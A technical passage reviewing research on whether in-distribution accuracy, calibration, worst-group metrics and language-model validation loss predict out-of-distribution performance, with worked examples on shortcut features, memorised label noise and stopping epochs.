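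Selection regret, the gap in OOD accuracy between the best candidate and the chosen one, is a more useful measure here. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained in the ordinary way on ID data alone has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of h(ID accuracy), where h is a fixed increasing function. If that is right, choosing among such models by ID accuracy gives a regret of at most two points. The chosen model has the highest ID accuracy, so its value of h is at least as high as any other model's. Its OOD accuracy is at most one point below that value, and any other model's is at most one point above its own. Close candidates may well rank differently on OOD data, but the choice between them then makes little difference to OOD accuracy.

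### Comparing accuracy with other metrics

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, compared accuracy with several other metrics on the same models. They fine-tuned nine network architectures, pretrained on ImageNet, on 36 image datasets, which they grouped into ten tasks with shared labels. Training on one dataset and testing on another with the same labels gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. They varied the training length, learning rate, amount of data and other settings to produce more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks.

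They calculated six metrics:

- Classification error is one minus accuracy.
- Negative log-likelihood is the log loss.
- Expected calibration error sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin.
- Adversarial error, which they measured at two strengths, is the error rate after an algorithm has made small changes to each image in order to fool the network.
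- Demographic disparity compares predictions between two groups of images that another algorithm finds in the data. The groups need not correspond to any human population.

They also scored the networks on copies of the ID test images altered with 17 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

For each pair of datasets, Wenzel and colleagues ranked the networks by an ID metric and by OOD classification error, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They averaged the correlations so that each task counted equally. Combining all the networks into one ranking would have been misleading because some datasets are harder than others both before and after the shift. The combined plot could show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy even if ID accuracy didn't predict OOD accuracy within any pair.

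Of the metrics measured on in-distribution (ID) data, classification error best predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) classification error, with an average correlation of about 0.49. Error on the corrupted copies came close, at 0.44. Wenzel and colleagues describe log-likelihood and adversarial error as weak predictors by comparison, and calibration error on ID data did not predict OOD error at all.

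A correlation of 0.49 is much weaker than the near-perfect trends on CIFAR-10.2. If the two scores were jointly normal, the better of two randomly chosen networks would have the lower ID error about two times in three. The figure is also an average over tasks that behave very differently, so it doesn't describe any one of them well.

### What a metric adds once accuracy is known

A metric may predict OOD error merely because it resembles accuracy. To check for this, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts OOD error from ID error for each pair of datasets. They then correlated each metric with the residuals, which are the differences between the networks' actual and predicted OOD errors. If two networks have the same ID error, a useful extra metric should give a better score to the one with lower OOD error.

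Error on corrupted images fails this test. Its correlation drops from 0.44 to 0.01, so it adds almost no information about OOD error beyond what ID error already provides. Log-likelihood and adversarial error also add little or nothing. The network's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning is among the most informative metrics after the adjustment. One weakness of the method is that it fits a straight line to untransformed errors, so where the true relation is curved, part of the residual reflects the curve and not a network's robustness.

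In a separate analysis, Wenzel and colleagues found that log loss and classification error mostly vary together, so the poor result for log loss needs careful interpretation. They looked for a few underlying factors that could account for all the metrics across networks, and a single factor covered both scores on ID data. This is probably because some networks learned the task better than others, which improves both scores. Log loss also measures other things, mainly confidence, but a network's confidence on ID data doesn't help much in predicting which labels it will get right on other data.

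Extreme values may also play a part. Most of the log losses in the study lay between 0 and 5, but some reached 10¹⁰, and Wenzel and colleagues had to compress the large values before running the factor analysis. A rank correlation depends on an outlier's position in the ranking, not its size, but a few confident errors can move a network far down the ranking.

The comparison so far judges metrics by how well they predict OOD classification error. Wenzel and colleagues also tested how well each metric's ID value predicts its own OOD value, for example whether a network with low ID calibration error also has low OOD calibration error. Most metrics predicted their own OOD values moderately well, with adversarial error doing best and calibration error worst.

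In the Gaussian example, the shift leaves the ranking by accuracy unchanged but changes the ranking by calibration error. It halves the right amount of confidence, so selecting by ID calibration error would give s = 3, although s = 1.5 is the calibrated choice on the target. In the study, better ID calibration went with higher OOD accuracy on some tasks and lower OOD accuracy on others.

### Four patterns in the scatter plots

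Plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each pair of datasets, Wenzel and colleagues found four typical shapes.

| Shape | Where it occurred | Consequence for choosing by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line or curve | nearly all pairs in Office-Home and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings | The choice is close to the best available |
| Vertical line | most pairs in SVIRO (images of car interiors); Camelyon17 | Networks nearly tie on ID data but differ on new data |
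| Horizontal line | some pairs in Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | Every network does badly, so there is little to gain |
| Shapeless cloud | other pairs in Terra Incognita | The choice is close to random |

Wenzel and colleagues doubt that the vertical line appears because the ID data is so easy that good and mediocre networks all score near 100%. If that were the reason, the same strong architectures should do best on the new data every time, but the order of the networks seemed largely random from one pair to the next.

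None of these 172 pairs showed a falling line, in which better ID accuracy consistently goes with worse OOD accuracy. Choosing by ID accuracy was therefore sometimes useless but not systematically harmful. The paper still recommends it to developers who have only ID data, though accuracy on a separate set of shifted data predicted OOD error better than any ID metric. All of the tasks involve classifying images with pretrained networks, so falling lines may still occur with other kinds of data or deliberately constructed shifts.

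Averaging over many datasets makes ID accuracy look much more reliable. Wenzel and colleagues published the mean ID and OOD error of each architecture, with the training settings chosen on ID data. DeiT, a version of the vision transformer, had the lowest errors (10.1% ID and 36.4% OOD), and DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). The rank correlation across the nine architectures works out at 0.99. This is somewhat reassuring for a team choosing one architecture for many future uses. The correlations within single pairs are more relevant to a team choosing one fine-tuned network for one hospital, because it doesn't benefit from the averaging.

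### When the worst-served group matters most

Overall accuracy is a much worse guide when the target is a small group of cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied subpopulation shift in *Change is Hard*. In this kind of shift, the proportions of the groups in the data change. A group might be all chest X-rays that show disease in patients of one sex. The label (here, disease) defines the class, and the other property (here, sex) is called an attribute.

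The main metric for judging models was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst. It is a cautious choice when the mix of groups in new data is unknown. Accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A model with high worst-group accuracy therefore stays accurate however the mix changes, as long as its accuracy within each group stays the same.

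Calculating worst-group accuracy requires attribute labels, which developers often don't have. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For six of the datasets, they tested which metric works best for choosing a checkpoint when only class labels are available. The table gives the worst-group accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with always choosing the best checkpoint. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

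| Choose the checkpoint with the | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest worst-class accuracy | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| highest balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| smallest gap between class accuracies | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| highest worst-class F1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| highest AUROC | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| highest overall accuracy | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of a model's per-class accuracies, and balanced accuracy is their average. AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

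Worst-class accuracy was the best metric for choosing a model on average across the six datasets, and it never lost more than 5 points on any of them. It wasn't the best on every dataset. On CelebA, a collection of faces, it lost 5.0 points, while balanced accuracy lost 4.4. The choice of metric hardly matters on MetaShift, where the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training data. But on CheXpert, where the classes are unbalanced and the smallest group makes up only 0.3%, choosing a model by overall accuracy would lose 31 points.

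A hypothetical example shows why the metrics fall in roughly this order. A network screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and the developer can set the threshold above which the network reports illness.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people identified | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy people cleared | 882 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 80% |
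| Worst-class F1 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| Precision of "ill" reports | 74% | 31% |

Worst-class accuracy and balanced accuracy are higher at the low threshold, and the gap between the class accuracies falls from 48 points to zero. Overall accuracy is higher at the high threshold because nine people in ten are healthy. F1 is also higher there, because it penalises false alarms as well as missed cases. AUROC is the same at both thresholds, since it depends only on how the network orders people. Two checkpoints can differ in the same way, ordering people equally well but placing very different numbers of ill people above the threshold. If the low AUROC result on CheXpert arose this way, moving the threshold would recover much of the loss without changing the checkpoint.

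Worst-class accuracy is also an upper bound on worst-group accuracy on the same data, because the accuracy of a class is a weighted average of the accuracies of the groups within it. A checkpoint with low accuracy on any class must therefore have low worst-group accuracy. But high worst-class accuracy doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A model can classify 90% of ill people correctly overall while missing most of those in a small group, and without attribute labels the developer wouldn't notice.

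The bottom row of the example shows that improving worst-class accuracy can lower precision, the share of the network's reports of illness that are correct. Lowering the threshold identifies 30 more ill people but adds 162 false alarms, so precision falls from 74% to 31%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between trained models. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, and the relationship was close to linear. They report the same pattern for many other metrics.

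A developer who selects for worst-group accuracy should therefore expect more false alarms. These may be acceptable in a first screening, but not when each positive report leads to surgery.

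## When does the ranking break down or reverse?

A shortcut feature can make every score computed on ID data favour the wrong model, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a label has two equally likely values. A core feature, such as cell shape, matches the label 80% of the time at every hospital. A shortcut feature, such as stain shade, matches it 95% of the time at the training hospitals but only 30% of the time at the target hospital. Each feature is equally reliable for both labels, and the two features' errors are independent. One model uses only the core feature, another uses only the shortcut, and a third combines them by Bayes' rule. All three output the correct probabilities for ID data, so the core model is always 80% confident and the shortcut model 95% confident.

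| Model uses | ID accuracy | ID log loss | ID Brier score | Target accuracy | Target log loss | Target Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| core feature | 80% | 0.500 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| shortcut | 95% | 0.199 | 0.05 | 30% | 2.11 | 0.63 |
| both | 95% | 0.160 | 0.04 | 30% | 1.60 | 0.52 |

The core model comes last on every ID metric in the table and first on every target metric. Worst-class accuracy and AUROC would lead to the same wrong choice, and calibration error can't be used to choose between the three models because all are perfectly calibrated on ID data. Using both features is no more accurate than using the shortcut alone, because the shortcut contributes log-odds of 2.94 and the core feature only 1.39, so the third model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree.

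Temperature scaling can't repair the shortcut model, even if the developer fits the temperature on labelled target data. The model is right on only 30% of that data, so the best positive factor for scaling the logits is as close to zero as possible, which moves every prediction toward 50%. That lowers the log loss to 0.693, still worse than the core model's 0.500, and leaves the accuracy at 30%. Recalibration works when only the confidence is wrong, as in the earlier Gaussian example, but here most of the predicted labels are wrong too.

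The ranking can reverse even while the shortcut still usually matches the label. The shortcut model's target accuracy equals the rate at which the shortcut matches the label, so it becomes less accurate than the core model once that rate drops below 80%. Its log loss becomes higher than the core model's sooner, once the rate drops below 84.7%, because each error made with 95% confidence has a loss of 3.00.

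*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar simulation with shape as the core feature and colour as the shortcut. Colour matched the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the OOD data. As p rose to 0.98, an ordinarily trained model approached 99% accuracy on the training data, while its OOD accuracy fell to 14%. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

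The same conflict can affect choices about a network's design. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but only in the training data. The paper applied classifiers to the internal features of two nine-layer networks at different depths. The last layer gave the best ID accuracy in both networks, but layer 6 gave the best OOD accuracy in one and layer 7 did in the other.

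### When ID accuracy says nothing about the target

As the opening section described, models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17 ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the test hospital. This is usually called underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training data and do equally well on ID data but differently elsewhere. If the core feature in the example also matched the label 95% of the time, the core and shortcut models would tie on every ID metric. Their target accuracies would be 95% and 30%, so choosing between them at random would lose an average of 32.5 points compared with choosing the core model.

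The solutions can differ by chance alone. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) compared ten copies of one network that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. The copies had similar ID accuracy but clearly different accuracy at the test hospital. More ID validation data would make estimates of the small ID differences more precise, but there is no reason to expect those differences to predict the large ones at the test hospital.

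### Reversals in real datasets

Teney and colleagues then looked for a relation between ID and OOD accuracy within each of the ten networks. They retrained only the last layer of each network for one to ten epochs and repeated this with ten random seeds, which produced 1,000 ordinary models. Within nearly every network, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The researchers had to zoom in on the plots to see this pattern because the ID accuracies covered such a narrow range.

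To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each member of a group to rely on different features. The falling trend then became obvious in some of the ten networks. OOD accuracy often improved with ID accuracy at first, peaked and then declined. They interpreted the decline as overfitting to the ID data. In other networks, the pattern remained hard to see even with the extra models.

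They tested five more datasets with standard training methods and without the diversity penalty, and reported some degree of reversal in four of them.

| Dataset | Shift | Relation between ID and OOD results |
|---|---|---|
| Research-paper abstracts in 172 categories | later period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, photographs of birds on two kinds of background | link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
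| CivilComments, toxic comments on news sites | worst group of commenters' topics | Clear when the whole network was trained, minimal when only the last layer was |
| Yearbook portraits | later period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmissions | later period | Mostly positive |

This evidence is weaker than the count of four out of five makes it seem. Waterbirds was designed to produce the reversal, and the target metric on CivilComments is worst-group accuracy, which often conflicts with overall accuracy anyway. The yearbook portraits would cause trouble only for a developer choosing among models that were already very good. The paper abstracts are the most worrying case, because nobody designed a shortcut into them and nearly every deployed model will face data that shifts over time.

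#### How a useful feature can make a model worse

Teney and colleagues explain the reversal with linear regression. They prove that adding a shortcut feature lowers the expected squared error on ID data, but raises it on OOD data if the feature's noise changes enough between the two.

In a simple example with one core feature x and one shortcut s, the outcome is y = x + ε, where ε is noise with variance 1. The shortcut is s = y + αn, where n is independent noise with variance 1 and α sets how noisy the shortcut is. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. The best model that uses both features predicts x + k(s − x), with k = 1/(1 + α²), because s − x is a noisy measurement of ε.

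If α is 0.5 on ID data, then k is 0.8. When this model meets data in which α has become α′, its expected squared error is

$$(1-k)^2 + k^2\alpha'^2 = 0.04 + 0.64\,\alpha'^2.$$

The shortcut model's error is 0.2 on ID data, a fifth of the core model's. If α′ is 2, it is 2.6, more than two and a half times the core model's. The two models tie when α′ is about 1.22. The shortcut points in the right direction throughout, and the model fails only because it relies on a measurement that has become noisier.

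#### Why earlier studies found no reversals

Wenzel and colleagues found that out-of-distribution performance did not fall as in-distribution performance rose in any of their 172 pairs of datasets, and took this as a sign that more accurate models were not overfitting to shortcuts. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies sampled their models too narrowly. To demonstrate this, they plotted all ten networks from their own Camelyon17 results together, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs. The falling trends disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Models from different networks differ much more than models from the same network, so combining them hides the falling trend within each network.

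They also criticise studies that keep only the model with the best ID accuracy from each training run. This excludes models with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy, so the results can't show a trade-off.

The demonstration is convincing for Camelyon17, but it doesn't establish that falling trends are hidden in the other pairs. Wenzel and colleagues varied the training settings as well as the architecture, so their pools of models were not especially narrow. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common reversals are. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two studies concern different choices. Selecting by ID accuracy did no systematic harm in Wenzel's experiments, where the candidates were separately trained networks, but it can do harm, even on the same dataset, when the candidates are epochs of one run or variants of one network.

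### Reversals hidden by averaging

A positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy across a whole OOD dataset can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. Suppose model 1 is more accurate than model 2 on ID data. On the OOD data, it is 3 points less accurate on 77% of the cases and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%. Model 1 still ranks first overall, by 0.23 × 20 − 0.77 × 3, or about 2.3 points, although it is less accurate on the 77%.

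Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

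$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{ID accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the selected examples}) + \lambda\,(S - \textstyle\sum_j s_j)^2,$$

where s_j is the weight of example j, S is the desired size of the subset and λ sets how strictly the method enforces that size. The correlation is taken across models after a probit transform. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, so they define a subset. The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

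| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, the other unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
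| PACS, photographs and drawings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 on the full set but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. On Camelyon17, Salaudeen and colleagues used a varied pool of 944 networks and found a positive relation across all the data from each unseen hospital, whereas Wenzel and colleagues saw a vertical line. The relation on a dataset therefore depends on the pool of models as well as on the hospitals.

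#### Could the selection itself create the effect?

OODSelect searches for examples on which the better models do worse, and with enough examples and few models, it would find some by chance alone. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the examples with one set of models and measuring the correlation with another. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker when the two sets had no architecture family in common.

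Smaller sample size alone doesn't explain the reversal, because random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often. A few extreme models are also an unlikely cause, since rank correlations gave similar results.

These checks rule out chance, but not labelling errors. In a two-class task, a model that recognises the true class 90% of the time will be marked correct on only 10% of the mislabelled examples. Better models would therefore score worse on those examples, including in a fresh set of models. It is implausible that 77% of the X-rays are mislabelled, but a smaller number of errors could lower the correlation for a subset that also contained many neutral examples.

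Salaudeen and colleagues also found evidence against this explanation when they tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on any of these datasets. The models with higher ID accuracy tended to be more accurate on the selected examples too, with correlations of 0.94 for the X-rays and at least 0.62 for every image dataset. If wrong labels caused the reversal, the better of these models should have scored lower on those examples. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what models learn from the ID training data, as it would if they had learned a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to shortcuts, because the ID and OOD examples may all have been new to them or all been in their training data.

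It is harder to tell what the subsets have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full set. Healthy images were about equally common in both. A seven-point difference is too small to define a clinical group that a hospital could check separately.

A developer who cares about average accuracy on the full OOD data can still choose a model by ID accuracy. This becomes risky if the model's future cases resemble the subset more than the full set, or if the developer specifically needs the model to work for the patients in that subset.

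### Benchmarks that rarely contain harmful shortcuts

The strong record of ID accuracy in the previous section may be partly due to the datasets researchers chose. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They then audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so in their view these datasets can't test whether a model is robust to shortcuts.

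*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) gives one such condition in an earlier version of the argument: the shortcut's link to the label must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise. In the worked examples above, the 30% match rate is a reversal, and the regression's noisier measurement weakens the signal relative to the noise.

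Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on held-out images from the same collection and on images from any other hospital where the patients were already being treated. Results from such a hospital would therefore fit the usual line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. But the model would fail on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

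A benchmark that claims to test robustness to shortcuts but contains no harmful ones can fairly be called misspecified. ID accuracy will still usually work if most real changes in data resemble those in the benchmarks, and a collection made up only of datasets where ID accuracy doesn't track OOD accuracy would make it seem less reliable than it is. But the audit found few datasets with harmful shortcuts, so ID accuracy's success on a long list of existing datasets is weak evidence that it will work on a new dataset that has one.

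### Labels that the model has memorised

Wrong labels in the training data can also turn the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks of different widths on Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including deliberately corrupted ones. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little corruption, but with more, the networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

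A repeat of the test used more than 400 pretrained networks on satellite images. The shortcut was the region of the world, which predicted the type of site in 90% of the training images. The OOD images came from a later period.

| Training labels | Network fits every training label | Shortcut present | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | yes | yes | positive |
| half corrupted | yes | yes | negative |
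| half corrupted | no | yes | positive, but weaker |
| half corrupted | yes | no | close to zero |

The reversal appeared only when the labels were noisy, the network memorised them and a shortcut was available. Early stopping, stronger regularisation and narrower networks all prevented complete memorisation, and the positive relation remained. But corrupting labels with a probability of one half is extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how much noise would cause a reversal in an ordinary dataset.

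Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier. The core feature points to the right label, so to fit a mislabeled example, the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features that happen to distinguish it. These weights do little damage on ID data, where the irrelevant features vary around zero and mostly cancel out, but a shift that moves many of those features together can outweigh the core feature.

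Their simulation has one core feature and 299 irrelevant ones, each with a variance of 0.1. Suppose the core feature contributes about 1 to the score of a typical example and each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.02. On ID data, the irrelevant features' combined contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(299 × 0.1), or 0.11. If the shift moves each of them by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 299 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 1.5, and most predictions flip.

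In the simulation, when a fifth of the labels were wrong, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. With clean labels, more data raised both. But Sanyal and colleagues computed the shift separately for each trained classifier, moving every irrelevant feature against the sign of its weight, which resembles a deliberate attack more than a change of hospital. As they rotated the shift to be more nearly orthogonal to the weights, the positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy gradually returned. The satellite experiment is better evidence for practice because its later images don't depend on the model.

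### The best stopping epoch depends on the test set

All of these failures can occur within a single training run. In Teney and colleagues' runs on the paper abstracts and on Waterbirds, the epoch with the highest ID accuracy often differed from the epoch with the highest OOD accuracy, so stopping by ID accuracy resulted in lower OOD accuracy. When they trained whole networks on CivilComments, ID and OOD performance usually peaked at different epochs and then declined. They connect this with earlier work on fine-tuning, in which pretrained models gained OOD accuracy quickly at first, then gradually lost their extra robustness.

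An invented example shows how one run can have several best stopping points. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a pretrained network start with only a core feature, which is normal with mean y and variance 1 on all data. Each epoch of fine-tuning adds 0.01 to the weight w of a shortcut. The shortcut is normal with variance 1 and mean by, where b is 1 on ID data and smaller on the other test sets. The network's accuracy is then

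$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+bw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For b of at least zero, accuracy is highest when w = b.

| Test set | Best epoch | Accuracy at that epoch | Accuracy at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID data (b = 1) | 100 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Shortcut half as strong (b = 0.5) | 50 | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Shortcut a quarter as strong (b = 0.25) | 25 | 84.9% | 81.2% |
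| Shortcut useless (b = 0) | 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |

A developer who stops at the best ID epoch loses about one point on the second test set and eight on the last. No single epoch is best for all four test sets, so even a developer with labelled OOD data could stop at the wrong time if those data came from a different shift than the target. The example assumes the network learns the core feature first. A network trained from scratch may learn an easy shortcut first, in which case stopping early would worsen OOD performance.

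Stopping when ID accuracy levels off can also end a run too soon. On the previous section's probit trend with a slope of ½, OOD accuracy rises from 87.8% to 91.5% when ID accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.7%. On 1,000 validation images, that ID gain is only seven more correct answers, which noise between epochs can easily hide. A developer would see a flat curve and stop while OOD accuracy was still rising. ID accuracy still ranks the checkpoints correctly in this case, but the validation set is too small to measure the difference reliably.

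### Warning signs

Near-ties on ID data are the main sign that the ranking may be uninformative. With 5,000 validation images and accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so smaller gaps between candidates mean little. Retraining one candidate from several random seeds is a more direct check. If the copies score about the same on ID data but differ widely on any shifted data the developer has, ID accuracy doesn't measure what separates them.

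A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can scramble it in the validation data, for example by assigning stain shades at random. In the opening example, this would cut the shortcut model's accuracy from 95% to 50% and leave the core model's at 80%. But the developer has to guess the shortcut, and a model may use features that no human would notice.

Unlabelled target data can give a warning without such a guess. The core and shortcut models in the example agree on 77% of ID cases but only 38% of target cases. A drop that large means at least one of them has become much less accurate, although it doesn't identify which.

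Training accuracy can show whether a model has memorised wrong labels. If careful relabelling of a sample suggests that about 10% of the training labels are wrong, a model that had learned the true labels perfectly would match only about 90% of the given ones. A model with 100% training accuracy has therefore memorised the errors, and on Sanyal's evidence its ID accuracy is a less reliable guide to OOD accuracy, particularly if a shortcut is also present.

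Within a single run, the sign of a reversal is that performance peaks on shifted data well before it peaks on ID data. A developer can detect this only by saving checkpoints throughout the run. Reversals hidden by averaging are the hardest to notice. Ranking the candidates separately for each known group of cases will reveal some of them, but it could easily have missed the one in the X-ray subset, because the recorded conditions there differed so little from those in the full set.

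## Does a language model's loss predict its results on other data?

Among language models trained on the same text, those with lower validation loss usually have lower loss on other text too. For these models, a proper score often gives the same ranking on ID data as on other data. Validation loss predicts results much less reliably when the models were trained on different text, or when developers care about something other than loss, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly.

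A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For its log loss, the true label is the next token in the text. Developers train the model on most of a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and measure validation loss on the rest. They then test the model on downstream tasks, which are often sets of multiple-choice questions.

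### A curve that relates two losses

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six corpora, some consisting mostly of web pages and one entirely of code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers measured each model's loss on the other corpora and on 11 downstream tasks, where they counted only the loss on the correct answer given the question. For each combination of training corpus and test set, the results lay close to a shifted power law:

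$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

Here L_x is a model's loss on the distribution it was trained on, and L_y is its loss on the other data. E_x is the loss that an ideal model, with unlimited parameters and training text, would still have on the training distribution, because no model can predict text perfectly. E_y is the ideal model's loss on the other data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated E_x and E_y by extrapolating how the losses fall as models and training sets grow, then fitted the positive numbers K and κ.

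The curve is monotone because its slope, Kκ(L_x − E_x)^(κ−1), is positive whenever L_x is above E_x. If two models lie on the same curve, the one with the lower validation loss also has the lower loss on the other data. The next table applies the published fits for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

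| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag loss (K = 0.93, κ = 1.08, E_y = 2.12) | ARC-Easy loss (K = 4.68, κ = 0.36, E_y = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.6 | 2.68 | 4.03 |
| 2.2 | 2.31 | 2.83 |

E_x is 1.97 in both fits. HellaSwag loss falls almost linearly with FineWeb-Edu loss because κ is close to 1. On ARC-Easy, the second improvement of 0.4 brings a larger gain than the first (1.21 compared with 0.77), as happens whenever κ is below 1.

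Validation loss can rank models correctly even when all of them are poor at the target task. For models trained on web text with little code, the loss on code fell more and more slowly as the loss on web text improved, approaching a value well above what training on code would achieve. Choosing by validation loss would still give the best of these models for writing code, but a developer would get better results by changing the corpus.

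The fitted curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much computation as any model used in the fit. The fits were noisier on downstream tasks and at high losses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that errors in E_x and E_y could make longer extrapolations inaccurate. They used only one training recipe, so they couldn't tell whether a different kind of network would follow the same curve.

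### What moves a model to another curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training at a time and checking whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Changing the corpus moved them to a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicate documents shifted the curve slightly.

Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text by a quite different mechanism, had little effect on the relationship between validation loss and results on other data. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once, the learning rate and weight decay had almost none. These choices do affect how low the validation loss gets for a given amount of computation. "Accuracy on the Line" reports a similar pattern in image classification.

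The table shows four of their models, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. C4 is a corpus of filtered web pages, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

| Model | Trained on | FineWeb-Edu validation loss | HellaSwag loss | PIQA loss | ARC-Easy loss | Mean loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417M parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 421M | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
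| Mamba, 368M | FineWeb-Edu | 2.98 | 3.10 | 4.01 | 5.42 | 4.18 |
| Llama, 417M | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

The Llama model trained on C4 has by far the worst validation loss on FineWeb-Edu in the table, yet it does best on HellaSwag and PIQA. A developer who used that loss to choose a model for such tasks would reject it. The loss is misleading partly because FineWeb-Edu resembles the training data of only one of the two Llama models.

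Averaging validation loss over several corpora doesn't solve this. The two Llama models have the same average validation loss over five corpora (3.58), but their mean task losses differ by 0.74. A third Llama model, trained on a version of The Pile, a mixed collection, has a lower average validation loss (3.41), but its mean task loss is 4.68, well above the 4.04 of the model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

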